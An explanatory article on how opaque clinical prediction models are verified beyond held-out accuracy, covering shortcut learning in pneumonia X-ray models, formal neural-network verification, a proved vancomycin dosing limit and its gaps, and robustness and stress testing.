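# Verifying Opaque Clinical AI Beyond Held-Out Accuracy

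## What a held-out test shows and what it leaves open

A clinical prediction model is a computer program that uses information about a patient to produce an estimate meant to help with that patient's care. Some models mark suspected disease on X-rays and scans. Others score the risk that a patient on a ward will deteriorate, suggest a drug dose, or sort patients' messages to their doctors by urgency. In a 2025 survey of 2,203 hospitals, 70% used AI to predict risks for inpatients, 55% to help interpret medical images and 41% to recommend treatments (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*).

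In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates many of these programs as medical devices. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports that the agency has authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, most of them through a route called 510(k). Under 510(k), the maker shows that a product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, but does not have to test it prospectively on people (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). As a result, much of the evidence for a device is often a good score on stored patient records.

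Older clinical scores are easy to follow. A doctor can add up the Wells score, which estimates the chance of a blood clot in the lung, from a short list of findings and see which ones contributed to the total. A neural network instead passes its input through many layers of arithmetic. Training adjusts the numbers in those layers, called parameters, until the outputs match the recorded answers. The chest X-ray network in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) had 6,963,081 parameters, which is small by present standards. A model is opaque if people cannot follow how it gets from input to output, even with full access to its parameters. Commercial secrecy is a separate obstacle, and removing it would not make the model's steps understandable.

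Anyone relying on an opaque model has to judge it largely by what it does. *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care* (Kelly, 2026) separates the confidence clinicians gain when an output fits their own reasoning from confidence based on measured performance, and argues that measured performance should decide deployment. Verification means gathering evidence that a model's behaviour meets a stated requirement. A specification is a requirement precise enough to check. It states what the model must or must not do, and for which inputs. "The model is accurate" is too vague to qualify, but "on adult X-rays from this hospital, the model flags at least 90% of pneumonias" and "changing the hospital's printed tag never changes the output" both do. A held-out test measures average performance, which is what the pneumonia requirement concerns, but it gives much weaker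 evidence for the tag requirement, which covers every possible X-ray.

### How the test works

In a held-out test, developers evaluate a model on records from the development data that they did not use to train it. They randomly divide patients for whom they already know the correct answers. Zech and colleagues put 70% of patients in a training group, 10% in a tuning group, which they used to decide when to stop training, and 20% in a test group. They divided the data by patient rather than by image because a network trained on one X-ray of a patient might do well on another by recognising the patient. After training, they ran the network on the test group and compared its outputs with the recorded diagnoses.

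Developers hold records back because a model can overfit, meaning that it fits accidents of its training data that do not recur elsewhere. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*. They used four real predictors and ten columns of pure noise to build models that predict death after injury, then tested each model on the same patients used to build it. They scored the models by AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it; 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. A model built on all 20,207 patients scored 0.815. Models built on small samples scored from 0.7 to just under 1, and on average far too high. Some developers still skip the precaution of holding records back. *Methodological guidance on clinical prediction models in mental health research* (2026) lists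 prediction models whose developers described no separate validation data.

Collins and colleagues have reservations about splitting data at random. Doing so wastes records when there are few of them, and developers may be tempted to split again until they like the result. Collins and colleagues prefer methods that repeatedly build and test the model on different portions of the data. They also object to calling the two parts of a split "independent", since both come from the same place. The same objection applies to the repeated methods, which also estimate performance in the population that supplied the data, though more efficiently.

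Another limit is that the test measures agreement with the recorded labels, which can be wrong. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise in which seven expert radiologists labelled 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia and all seven agreed on 52 of them.

A good held-out result supports a claim about the model's average performance, judged against the recorded labels, on patients drawn from the same source as the development data. The evidence for that claim can be strong, and the model's opacity doesn't weaken it, because counting errors doesn't require understanding how the model works.

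### From a good score to a true alarm

Turning a risk score into an alarm requires choosing a threshold. Sensitivity is then the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model does not flag. When the alarm sounds, a nurse wants to know how likely it is to be true. Neither figure gives that probability, which depends heavily on how common the condition is.

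The counts below are for a hypothetical model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, applied to 10,000 patients, 2% of whom have the condition it detects.

| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 980 | 1,160 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 8,820 | 8,840 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of 1,160 alarms, 180 are true, or about 15.5%. The model has wrongly flagged only a tenth of the healthy patients, but there are 49 healthy patients for every sick one. In general,

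share of alarms that are true = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)),

where prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition. Raise the prevalence to 20% and the same model's alarms are true 69% of the time. For half the alarms to be true at 2% prevalence, specificity would have to reach about 98.2%.

Real figures can be far worse. Zech and colleagues ran a pneumonia model on X-rays from Indiana, 1.0% of which showed the disease. They set the threshold to catch at least 95% of cases, as a screening service might. Only 1.3% of the flagged images showed pneumonia, or about one in 77. The model's AUROC on the same images was 0.815, which many readers would consider respectable.

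AUROC also does not measure calibration, the agreement between the risks a model predicts and how often the event happens. If a program halved every risk estimate, the order of the patients and the AUROC would stay the same, but decisions based on those estimates could change. In an example from Van Calster and colleagues, a clinic offers a biopsy when the estimated risk of high-grade prostate cancer reaches 10%, so a model that overstates risk will send many men for biopsies they do not need.

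### How much a clean record proves

Averages are a poor guide to rare disasters. Suppose a hospital fears one particular failure, say a suggested dose ten times too high, and sees none in *n* test cases. The failure rate need not be zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean cases in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

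For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, which leaves *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a note that urges surgeons to learn it, takes it from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley with the title *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?*

If a system has no failures in 300 test cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1%. The bound falls to 0.1% with 3,000 failure-free cases and to 1 in 10,000 with about 30,000. A single failure raises the bound to roughly 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of cases, so the tester then needs about 47,000 cases to reach 1 in 10,000.

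*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a 2024 review of drug-safety methods, notes that the rule also applies to subgroups. In that case, *n* is the size of the subgroup. If 1% of those 30,000 patients have a transplanted kidney, the clean record covers 300 transplant patients, and the bound for them is 1%, a hundred times looser than the bound for all 30,000.

The bound holds only if the test cases are independent, which several X-rays of one patient are not, and if someone can recognise a failure on seeing it. Most importantly, it holds only for patients who come from the same source as the test cases.

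### A pneumonia model that recognised the hospital

Distribution shift is a difference between the patients or data a model was built on and those it is used on. It is most harmful when a model relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no medical bearing on it. The classic demonstration is a 2018 study by Zech and colleagues, who knew of no earlier study that had checked whether X-ray networks worked on images from other hospitals. Newer networks have long since replaced the one they used, and their figures do not apply to any current product.

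One study used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The researchers trained a model on the NIH and Mount Sinai images together and kept the Indiana images for external validation, which means testing a model on data from a hospital or population not used in its development. The model's AUROC was 0.931 on held-out images from the two training hospitals and 0.815 on the Indiana images.

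Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so about nine in ten of the pneumonia images in the pooled data came from Mount Sinai, and about eight in ten of the others came from the NIH. The AUROC measures how often a model scores a randomly chosen pneumonia image above a randomly chosen image without pneumonia. In nearly three-quarters of these pairs, the pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai and the other is from the NIH. A rule that used only the hospital would rank all those pairs correctly and do no better than chance on most of the rest. Zech and colleagues calculated the AUROC of such a rule and got 0.861.

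An X-ray contains ample evidence of where it was taken. The researchers trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH test images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. The metal tokens that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right were strong cues, but most regions of the image were enough to identify the hospital without them.

This shows only that the pneumonia model could have used a patient's hospital to predict pneumonia, not that it did. To test whether it did, the researchers trained a model on each of five sets of 20,000 patients. Every set had half its patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. Only the division of the cases between the hospitals differed.

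| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC, same two hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the training data contained no link between hospital and disease, the model did equally well on held-out data from the training hospitals and on data from Indiana. The stronger the link, the higher the held-out score, but every model trained on data with such a link did worse at Indiana than the one trained on balanced data. This is the most persuasive part of the study because the researchers varied the suspected cause and performance changed with it.

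The pooled model did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals it was trained on. It scored 0.815 in Indiana and, when each training hospital was measured separately, 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. The held-out score of 0.931 was misleading, so the fall to 0.815 does not show that the model collapsed at an unfamiliar hospital. The study is limited because Indiana supplied only 39 pneumonia images, which leaves wide margins of error, and because the hospitals labelled their images by different methods. In three of the five comparisons that used unaltered data, performance was significantly worse at outside hospitals.

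A model can learn a shortcut even when it is developed and tested at a single hospital. A network correctly classified all 6,254 test X-rays from Mount Sinai as inpatient or emergency department, and pneumonia was more common among the inpatients. The two departments used scanners from different makers, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images by hand. A held-out test cannot expose this kind of shortcut because the test images contain the same link between scanner and pneumonia as the training images, so using the shortcut raises the model's score.

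Van Calster and colleagues report a similar case in hip X-rays. A model for detecting fractures had an AUROC of 0.78 on a random held-out set. This dropped to 0.67 when the researchers compared fracture patients with others of similar age, sex, weight and history. When they also matched patients on hospital details, such as the scanner and the urgency of the order, it dropped to 0.52, barely better than chance. The first drop does not discredit the model, since age and a recent fall are relevant to whether a hip is broken, but the second is more concerning because the make of the scanner is irrelevant to the diagnosis.

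### Four questions the score leaves open

A held-out set contains only what its source recorded, so it has few rare cases and no unprecedented ones. Common cases dominate the average score, and two models with equal scores may behave differently on inputs missing from the set. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, 2026) describes a classifier that had an AUROC of 0.961 but failed a stability check because too many of its decisions flipped when the input changed slightly and the patient's condition stayed the same.

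The question researchers have studied most is how a model will perform at other hospitals. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study of 104 heart disease models whose median AUROC was 0.76 in development and 0.64 on outside data. About a third of that drop arose because the outside patients, who came from clinical trials, were more alike and so harder to rank. A single outside test does not show how a model will perform everywhere else. When researchers tested a model that predicts death from COVID-19 on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries, the expected AUROC in a new group ranged from 0.63 to 0.87. Critics most often cite the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial alarm that did far worse in outside tests than in its internal ones.

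Reported rates of external validation vary widely. *Artificial intelligence in spine care*, a 2026 review, found it in 53% of its studies, often with lower performance than on internal splits. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a broader 2026 review, found external or multicentre validation in only 5.5% of the records it charted. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of devices whose public FDA summaries reported testing at more than one site rose from 20% to over 50%. This is an improvement, but the sites may not be new to the model. For example, the pooled pneumonia model scored 0.931 at two hospitals that had both supplied its training data.

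A test result can also go out of date. In a study of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, increasingly overestimated the risk. At the start, it predicted an average risk of 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, it predicted 7.6%, and 2.8% died. Van Calster and colleagues note that its AUROC showed no steady decline, so anyone monitoring only AUROC would have missed the change. ONC, the US government's health information technology office, reported in 2025 that 79% of hospitals using predictive AI did some evaluation or monitoring after it went live, but fewer did so for all or most of their models.

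Finally, a held-out test cannot show whether using the model helps patients, because nobody who treated the patients in its stored records had seen the model's output. A model can rank patients accurately by risk and still change nothing, because staff already knew who was ill or have stopped answering an alarm that is usually false. If doctors do act on a correct warning and prevent the event, the prediction looks wrong afterwards. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials that measured the effect on patients. They linked 34 of 1,357 FDA-authorised devices to registered trials, and three of those trials had a main outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life. They found the trials through links in the FDA's summaries, so they will have missed some. If they missed nine in every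 ten, the true count would still be about 30 of the 1,357 devices.

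## Mathematical proof of how a network behaves

A tester may try thousands of printed hospital tags and still miss one that changes a model's output. A mathematical proof can cover every tag at once. This is possible even for an opaque model, because a program with access to the parameters can analyze the network's multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps without anyone knowing what they mean.

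*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) sets out the problem in its general form. A network computes a function *f* that turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers. The tester chooses a set *X* of inputs and a property that the outputs must have, which amounts to naming a forbidden set of outputs. The task is to decide whether

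for every *x* in *X*, *f*(*x*) lies outside the forbidden set.

Programs called verifiers attempt this by searching for a counterexample, an input in *X* whose output is forbidden. If a verifier finds one, the network fails the requirement and the tester has a concrete failure to study. If it rules out every counterexample, it has proved that the network meets the requirement. It may also run out of time without reaching either result.

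*X* usually contains infinitely many inputs, so a verifier cannot run the network on each one and has to work with whole ranges. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) note in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* that an exact answer is possible when the network and both sets are piecewise linear, meaning they are made up of straight pieces. Many networks qualify because their only non-linear step is the ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Even then, verifiers often save time by computing bounds that are wider than the true range of outputs.

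### Bounding a small network

For example, if x is between −1 and 1, the network y = relu(x) + relu(−x) meets the requirement that y never exceeds 1.5, because y is the absolute value of x and cannot exceed 1. A verifier has to prove this from the arithmetic.

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, carries a range of values through each step. As x runs from −1 to 1, relu(x) and relu(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so the method bounds their sum between 0 and 2. This range is too wide to establish the limit of 1.5. The method adds the two largest values even though they can't occur together, since one requires x to be 1 and the other requires x to be −1.

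Branch-and-bound deals with this by splitting the inputs and bounding each part separately. Here the useful place to split is x = 0.

| Inputs | relu(x) | relu(−x) | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |

The two rows cover every input, and y is at most 1 in both, which proves the requirement. If the requirement had been y ≤ 0.9, splitting could not have proved it, and the search would have found x = 1 as a counterexample.

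Better bounds can make the split unnecessary. Between −1 and 1, relu(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2. Using that line for both terms gives

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1.

The x cancels, and the requirement follows in one step. Linear bounds preserve both terms' dependence on the same x, which interval bounds discard.

Splitting takes a lot of computation in real networks because each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative may need its own split. With *k* such ReLUs there are up to 2ᵏ cases, so thirty can give more than a billion. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026), which describes the latest version of a verifier from Vanderbilt University, attributes the failure of exact analysis on large networks to this exponential growth.

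### What current verifiers can prove

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an annual competition between verifiers. The organisers ran thirteen tools on hardware of equal cost. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with branch-and-bound. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, producing 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming agent.

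A success rate of 94% is weak evidence about hospital models. The entrants vote on which sets of problems count, and many of the networks are small or simplified. The two vision transformers, a type of image network, have about 70,000 parameters each and classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. For an object detector, the proposers replaced the main part of the original network with a much smaller one. Size alone is not decisive, since one set of problems uses an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of those problems alter only a single pixel.

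One set of problems involves medicine. It uses two networks of about 4,000 parameters that sort sentences into two classes, one of them trained on data about harmful advice from medical chatbots. The proposers took a sentence, generated rewordings of it, turned each version into a point with 30 coordinates and drew the smallest box that contained all the points. A verifier then had to prove that the network assigns every point in the box to the right class. Such a proof covers infinitely many points, but some of them correspond to no sentence, and a rewording that the proposers didn't generate may fall outside the box.

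Verifiers also have bugs. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer and NeuralSAT, in fourth place, had 94. Rounding is another problem, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while the computer that runs the network rounds at every step. An output very close to the forbidden set can therefore fall inside or outside it. The organisers chose a single version of the software that runs the networks, which made borderline cases reproducible but did not establish which answer is right.

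### A proved limit on antibiotic doses

How a network's output affects a patient depends on the patient's body, which is not covered by verifying the network alone. In *Vancomycert*, Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026) considered the network and the body together for a network that chooses doses of vancomycin, an antibiotic for severe infections. Too much vancomycin damages the kidneys, and too little fails to treat the infection. The researchers set out to prove that automated dosing would never push the concentration in the blood above a safe limit, however many doses the patient received.

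They describe the body as a single well-mixed volume. After a dose *D* by mouth, the concentration at time *t* is

C(D, t) = [D × kₐ / (V × (kₐ − kₑ))] × (exp(−kₑt) − exp(−kₐt)),

where kₐ is the rate at which the body absorbs the drug, kₑ is the rate at which it eliminates the drug and V is the volume through which the drug spreads. The concentration rises while absorption dominates and then falls. For several doses, the researchers add up one such curve per dose, each starting when the patient takes that dose.

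The network receives the current concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and returns a dose every 12 hours. It has two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units, and about 9,000 parameters. Its training data came from 50 simulated patients dosed for 24 days by a simple set of rules.

Write *L* for the limit, *c* for the concentration when the network makes its decision and *f*(*c*) for the dose it chooses. The researchers require that, for every *c* from 0 to *L* and at every later time *t*,

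c + C(f(c), t) ≤ L.

In other words, the new dose must fit into the room that remains below the limit. A verifier cannot handle this directly because of the exponentials and the unlimited time. But a single dose has one peak, at t* = ln(kₐ/kₑ) / (kₐ − kₑ), and a dose that is safe at its peak is safe at all other times. Once t* is in the formula, everything except the dose becomes a constant. Call it *K*, the peak rise in concentration per milligram. The requirement shrinks to

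c + K × f(c) ≤ L,

which is linear in the dose.

Some illustrative numbers show what this allows. Suppose absorption is 1.0 per hour, elimination is 0.1 per hour, the volume is 50 litres, the limit is 20 mg/L and the patient's current level is 12 mg/L. The peak comes at ln(10)/0.9, or about 2.56 hours. Then

K = [1.0 / (50 × 0.9)] × (exp(−0.256) − exp(−2.56)) ≈ 0.0155 mg/L per mg.

The level can rise by another 8 mg/L, so the largest safe dose is 8/K, or about 517 mg. If the level were 19 mg/L, the largest safe dose would be about 65 mg. The requirement is cautious because it ignores that the body is eliminating the drug already in the blood. In this model, the patient's level would peak at about 17.7 mg/L after a 517 mg dose.

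Sirman and colleagues wrote the requirement in Vehicle, a language that translates one specification for both a verifier and a proof assistant. The verifier, Marabou, searched for a violation among all combinations of concentrations from 0 to *L*, temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C, white cell counts from 7,500 to 20,000 per microlitre, ages from 18 to 89 and weights from 50 to 100 kg. Marabou could not handle the inequality as written, so the researchers split it into two conditions. When the concentration is up to 99% of *L*, the new peak must stay strictly below *L*. When the concentration is in the last 1%, the dose must be smaller than a tiny amount that they treat as zero.

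They then extended the proof from one dose to any number of doses using Rocq, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of a proof that people have written. The proof is by induction. A single dose is safe because of the requirement. Suppose that the total from the doses so far never exceeds *L*, and that the patient takes one more. Until that moment the new dose adds nothing. If the interval between doses is at least as long as the time to the peak, all the earlier doses are past their peaks afterwards, so their combined contribution can only fall from its value *c* at the moment of the decision. Under the requirement, *c* plus the new dose's contribution stays within *L*, so the new total does too. The same step works for every later dose. With the numbers above, the peak comes after 2.56 hours and the doses are 12 hours apart, so the condition on the interval holds.

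### What the vancomycin theorem leaves out

The theorem sets a maximum concentration but no minimum, so a controller that gave every patient a tiny dose of vancomycin would satisfy all of these requirements and leave the infection untreated. Sirman and colleagues did not evaluate how well their network treats patients, and they say they built it to show that a network can meet the specification. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026), which uses the same case, assumes that the network has learned to give the best dose.

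Requirements with both a lower and an upper limit can be proved. *Glycemic Safety Tube* (2026) proves that an artificial pancreas, a device that doses insulin automatically, keeps glucose within safe limits for all patients in a stated range. The proof does not require fitting the model to each patient. However, the device's controller is an explicit formula, not an opaque network.

A more basic problem is that the equation describes a drug that a patient swallows and absorbs. Doctors treat systemic infections with intravenous vancomycin because the gut absorbs very little of the drug, and they use the oral form mainly for bowel infections. If the 517 mg from the example ran into a vein over one hour, the patient's level would reach about 20.7 mg/L by the end of the hour, even after allowing for elimination. A dose that the theorem permits would therefore exceed the safety limit. Sirman and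 colleagues describe their method as applicable to any oral drug, which is fair, but it needs a different equation for intravenous vancomycin, the form hospitals mostly use. They also acknowledge that more accurate models of vancomycin divide the body into several compartments.

The theorem's definitions use the starting concentration to determine the first dose but leave it out of the running total, which counts only drug from the doses given. From the second dose onwards, the network receives that total instead of the true level. For example, the patient who starts at 12 mg/L receives 517 mg. Twelve hours later, the blood contains about 3.6 mg/L of the original drug and about 3.5 mg/L from the dose, or 7.1 mg/L in all, but the theorem's total is 3.5 mg/L. At that total, the requirement allows a second dose of about 1,070 mg, which would raise the true level to about 22 mg/L while the theorem's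 total stayed under 20 mg/L.

The theorem therefore protects only patients who start with no vancomycin in their blood, and its stated coverage of everyone who starts below the limit is misleading. The repair looks easy, because the same induction would work if the total included the leftover drug, the network received the full level, and the leftover drug was only declining. A device that measured the blood before each dose would already supply the full level, but the theorem also assumes exact measurements.

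The Rocq proof holds for any values of kₐ, kₑ and V that meet its conditions, but Marabou checks the network for one set of values at a time. Using the check in practice therefore requires knowing the patient's values, which can change during treatment, partly because vancomycin can harm the kidneys that remove it. If elimination in the example fell by half, the largest dose the requirement allows would drop from 517 to about 468 mg, and the earlier check would no longer apply.

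Rocq also accepts Marabou's answer as an axiom, without proof, so a bug in Marabou or in the translation could invalidate the whole theorem. Sirman and colleagues acknowledge this. The competition results suggest that the risk is real, although Marabou was not among the tools in 2026. The remedy is for verifiers to produce a certificate that a second program can check, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal for the competition.

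In this case, a simpler design would avoid the axiom. The Rocq proof works for any function that meets the requirement, whether or not it is a neural network. A line of code that capped every dose at (L − c)/K would meet it without a proof from Marabou. The theorem about blood levels would then be the more useful result, since it shows which cap is enough. Solvers can also check outputs one at a time during use, as researchers have done with written reports and insulin monitors, which the section "Checks that run with each prediction" covers.

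### Proofs about small changes to an image

No comparable cap exists for an image classifier, because there is no simple formula for the right answer. Most proofs about images therefore concern local robustness. The tester takes an image that the network classifies correctly and allows every pixel to become lighter or darker by up to ε. The network is robust at that image if no combination of these changes alters the label it assigns. On a scale of 256 grey levels, ε = 2/255 lets each pixel change by up to two levels, which few people would notice.

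Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has also proved robustness. It can be far below ordinary accuracy, even in networks trained to be easy to verify. Ladner and colleagues report that one network classified 83.5% of small colour photographs of everyday objects correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0% at ε = 2/255. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of 8/255, classified 57.2% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35.5%. Across six such networks and 60,000 checks, α,β-CROWN gave no answer within 1,000 seconds in about 5% of cases.

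Each of these proofs covers only one image, so every new X-ray needs its own. Robustness also doesn't imply accuracy, since a network that gave every X-ray the same label would be perfectly robust. Nor do tiny changes to pixels represent the distribution shift between hospitals well. Researchers have tried to specify more realistic changes, but so far only on a small scale. One set of problems in the competition covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. Another uses a second network to generate slanted handwritten digits, so its proofs cover only the distortions that network can produce.

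Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, runs the network on each and takes the most common label as the answer, so it does not require analysing the network's internal arithmetic. If a label wins by a large majority, a small change to the original image cannot change the answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning label has at least a share *p* of the votes, the answer stays the same for any change of total size up to σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For *p* = 99%, that is about 2.3σ. The share is estimated from a finite number of copies, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. The guarantee applies only to the voting procedure, so a hospital that ran the original network once per image would not have it.

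*CalCErt* (2026) extends certification from labels to calibration, aiming to guarantee that a medical image classifier's stated confidence stays reliable when someone alters the image within set limits. It cites earlier uses of smoothing on medical images, including segmentation.

### Sampling in place of proof on lung X-rays

Segmentation networks are even harder to verify because they label every pixel of an image, for example as lung or not lung. An X-ray of 512 by 512 pixels therefore has 262,144 outputs to check. According to *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), formal methods either cannot handle large segmentation networks or return bounds too wide to be useful, and even the leading competitions include only ones with fewer than a million parameters.

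For such cases, Tumlin and colleagues include a sampling method in NNV3 and list lung X-rays among its applications. The figures for lung X-rays come from *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025), a paper by several of the same researchers. Their 14.8-million-parameter network outlines the lungs.

The tester chooses a type of alteration, such as darkening some of the bright pixels, and a rule for drawing alterations at random. The method runs the network on up to 4,000 altered copies of one X-ray and finds the region that their outputs span. It then runs another 8,000 copies and widens the region according to how far their outputs stray from it, with an allowance for one outlier. A pixel counts as robust if every output in the region gives it its original label, and its status is unknown if the region allows more than one label.

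With 8,000 samples, Hashemi and colleagues obtain 99.7% confidence that the region contains the outputs for at least 99.9% of alterations. The arithmetic resembles the rule of three. If the region missed 0.1% of alterations, 8,000 samples would contain eight misses on average, and the chance of seeing no more than one would be about

e⁻⁸ × (1 + 8) ≈ 0.003.

They applied the analysis to 200 test images, and it took 5.6 minutes on average. The time depends mainly on how fast the network runs, so the method avoids the rapid growth in cases that makes exact proof impractical. Tumlin and colleagues' own demonstration used a small object detector. With 9,230 samples, they reached 99.9% for both figures in about two minutes for each of three requirements.

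This is a statistical result about random alterations of one image. Up to one alteration in a thousand may produce an output outside the region, and an attacker would look for those. Errors from a faulty detector do not follow the tester's chosen distribution either. Lowering the limit from one in a thousand to one in a million at the same confidence would take about eight million samples per image. The 99.9% does not measure the share of patients whose lungs the network outlines correctly. If the original outline was wrong, the method may show that it stays wrong when the image is altered.

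### Why "detects pneumonia correctly" has no formal specification

All of these proofs start from a requirement written as a condition on numbers. Bollig's (2026) lecture notes, *Verification of Neural Networks*, explain why correct classification is not such a requirement. To prove that a network recognises dogs, one would first have to define mathematically which pictures show a dog. That is extremely difficult, and with such a definition one would probably not need the network.

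The same goes for pneumonia, with the added complication that an X-ray does not always show whether the patient has it. A specification would have to give the correct diagnosis for every possible grid of pixel values. But an infection and fluid from a failing heart can look alike, so two patients with near-identical images may need opposite answers. Expert opinion cannot resolve this, since radiologists often disagree about the same X-ray. A list of labelled X-rays cannot either, because proving that a network gives the recorded label for each image on the list is the same as running a held-out test.

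What testers can specify is usually one part of what a clinic wants, and a bad model can often satisfy it.

| Clinical aim | Requirement that a verifier can check | A bad model that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the infection without harming the kidneys | The drug level never exceeds 20 mg/L | One that gives almost no drug |
| Ignore noise in the image | No change of up to two grey levels per pixel alters this image's label | One that calls every X-ray normal |
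| Treat men and women fairly | Changing only the recorded sex never changes the output | One that infers sex from the patient's other data |

Tumlin and colleagues proved that a fairness requirement like the one in the last row held for 87 to 89% of cases in a set of census records. Such a requirement may not be desirable in medicine, since sex affects the risk of many diseases.

These requirements are still useful, because a counterexample to any of them exposes a real fault and a proof removes one specific worry. For example, a tester can let every pixel in the corner of an X-ray that holds the hospital's tag take any value, and use a verifier to check whether the output can change. A proof that it cannot would show that nothing in that corner affects the output for that image. It would not show that the model ignores the hospital, because most other regions of the image also reveal it.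 To rule out the shortcut completely, the tester would have to specify every way an X-ray can reveal where it was taken, which is about as hard as specifying what pneumonia looks like.

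## Laboratory stress tests

A stress test is easier to set up than a proof because the tester only has to know how the output should respond to deliberate changes in the inputs. This is often clear even when the diagnosis has no formal definition.

| Change to the input | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Add a little noise to an X-ray | Give the same answer |
| Blur the X-ray until nobody could read it | Ask for a better image |
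| Erase the tumour | Stop reporting a tumour |
| Double the patient's weight | Raise a dose that depends on weight |
| Retell the same history in the patient's own words | Give the same answer |

A perturbation test makes a medically unimportant change, while a counterfactual test changes one fact about the case and checks whether the output changes as that fact requires. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes a counterfactual test in which the language model being tested makes the smallest realistic change to a case intended to lead to a specified different answer, then answers the rewritten question. In a question about the first dose of heparin, a drug that prevents clots, the model raised the patient's weight from 50 to 100 kg, and its answer changed as intended. In another question, it changed the patient from a 24-year-old man to a 24-year-old woman, but its answer stayed the same, so it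 had incorrectly identified what its answer depended on.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) showed why a held-out test cannot replace stress tests. Training a neural network starts from random numbers determined by a setting called the seed, and changing the seed produces a different model from the same data and code. Training is underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. Developers cannot use the held-out score to choose between these models, so chance partly determines which one reaches a hospital.

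Underspecification differs from the failure of the pneumonia model that recognised the hospital, because that model's shortcut raised its held-out score. In an underspecified case, a model can score just as well without the shortcut, and the random seed affects how heavily the model relies on it.

The researchers trained ten copies of a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. The copies differed only in the random starting point for the last stage of training. Their AUROCs were similar on the standard test set of 3,712 images. On 287 images from a type of camera absent from the training data, their AUROCs varied more than the smaller sample would explain (p = 0.007). Two of the copies had almost the same calibration on all four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one.

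A similar experiment on skin photographs gave weaker evidence. The ten copies differed in accuracy more than chance would suggest on only one of the four skin types tested (p = 0.03). With four tests, at least one result that strong would appear by chance about one time in nine. The researchers call the finding exploratory.

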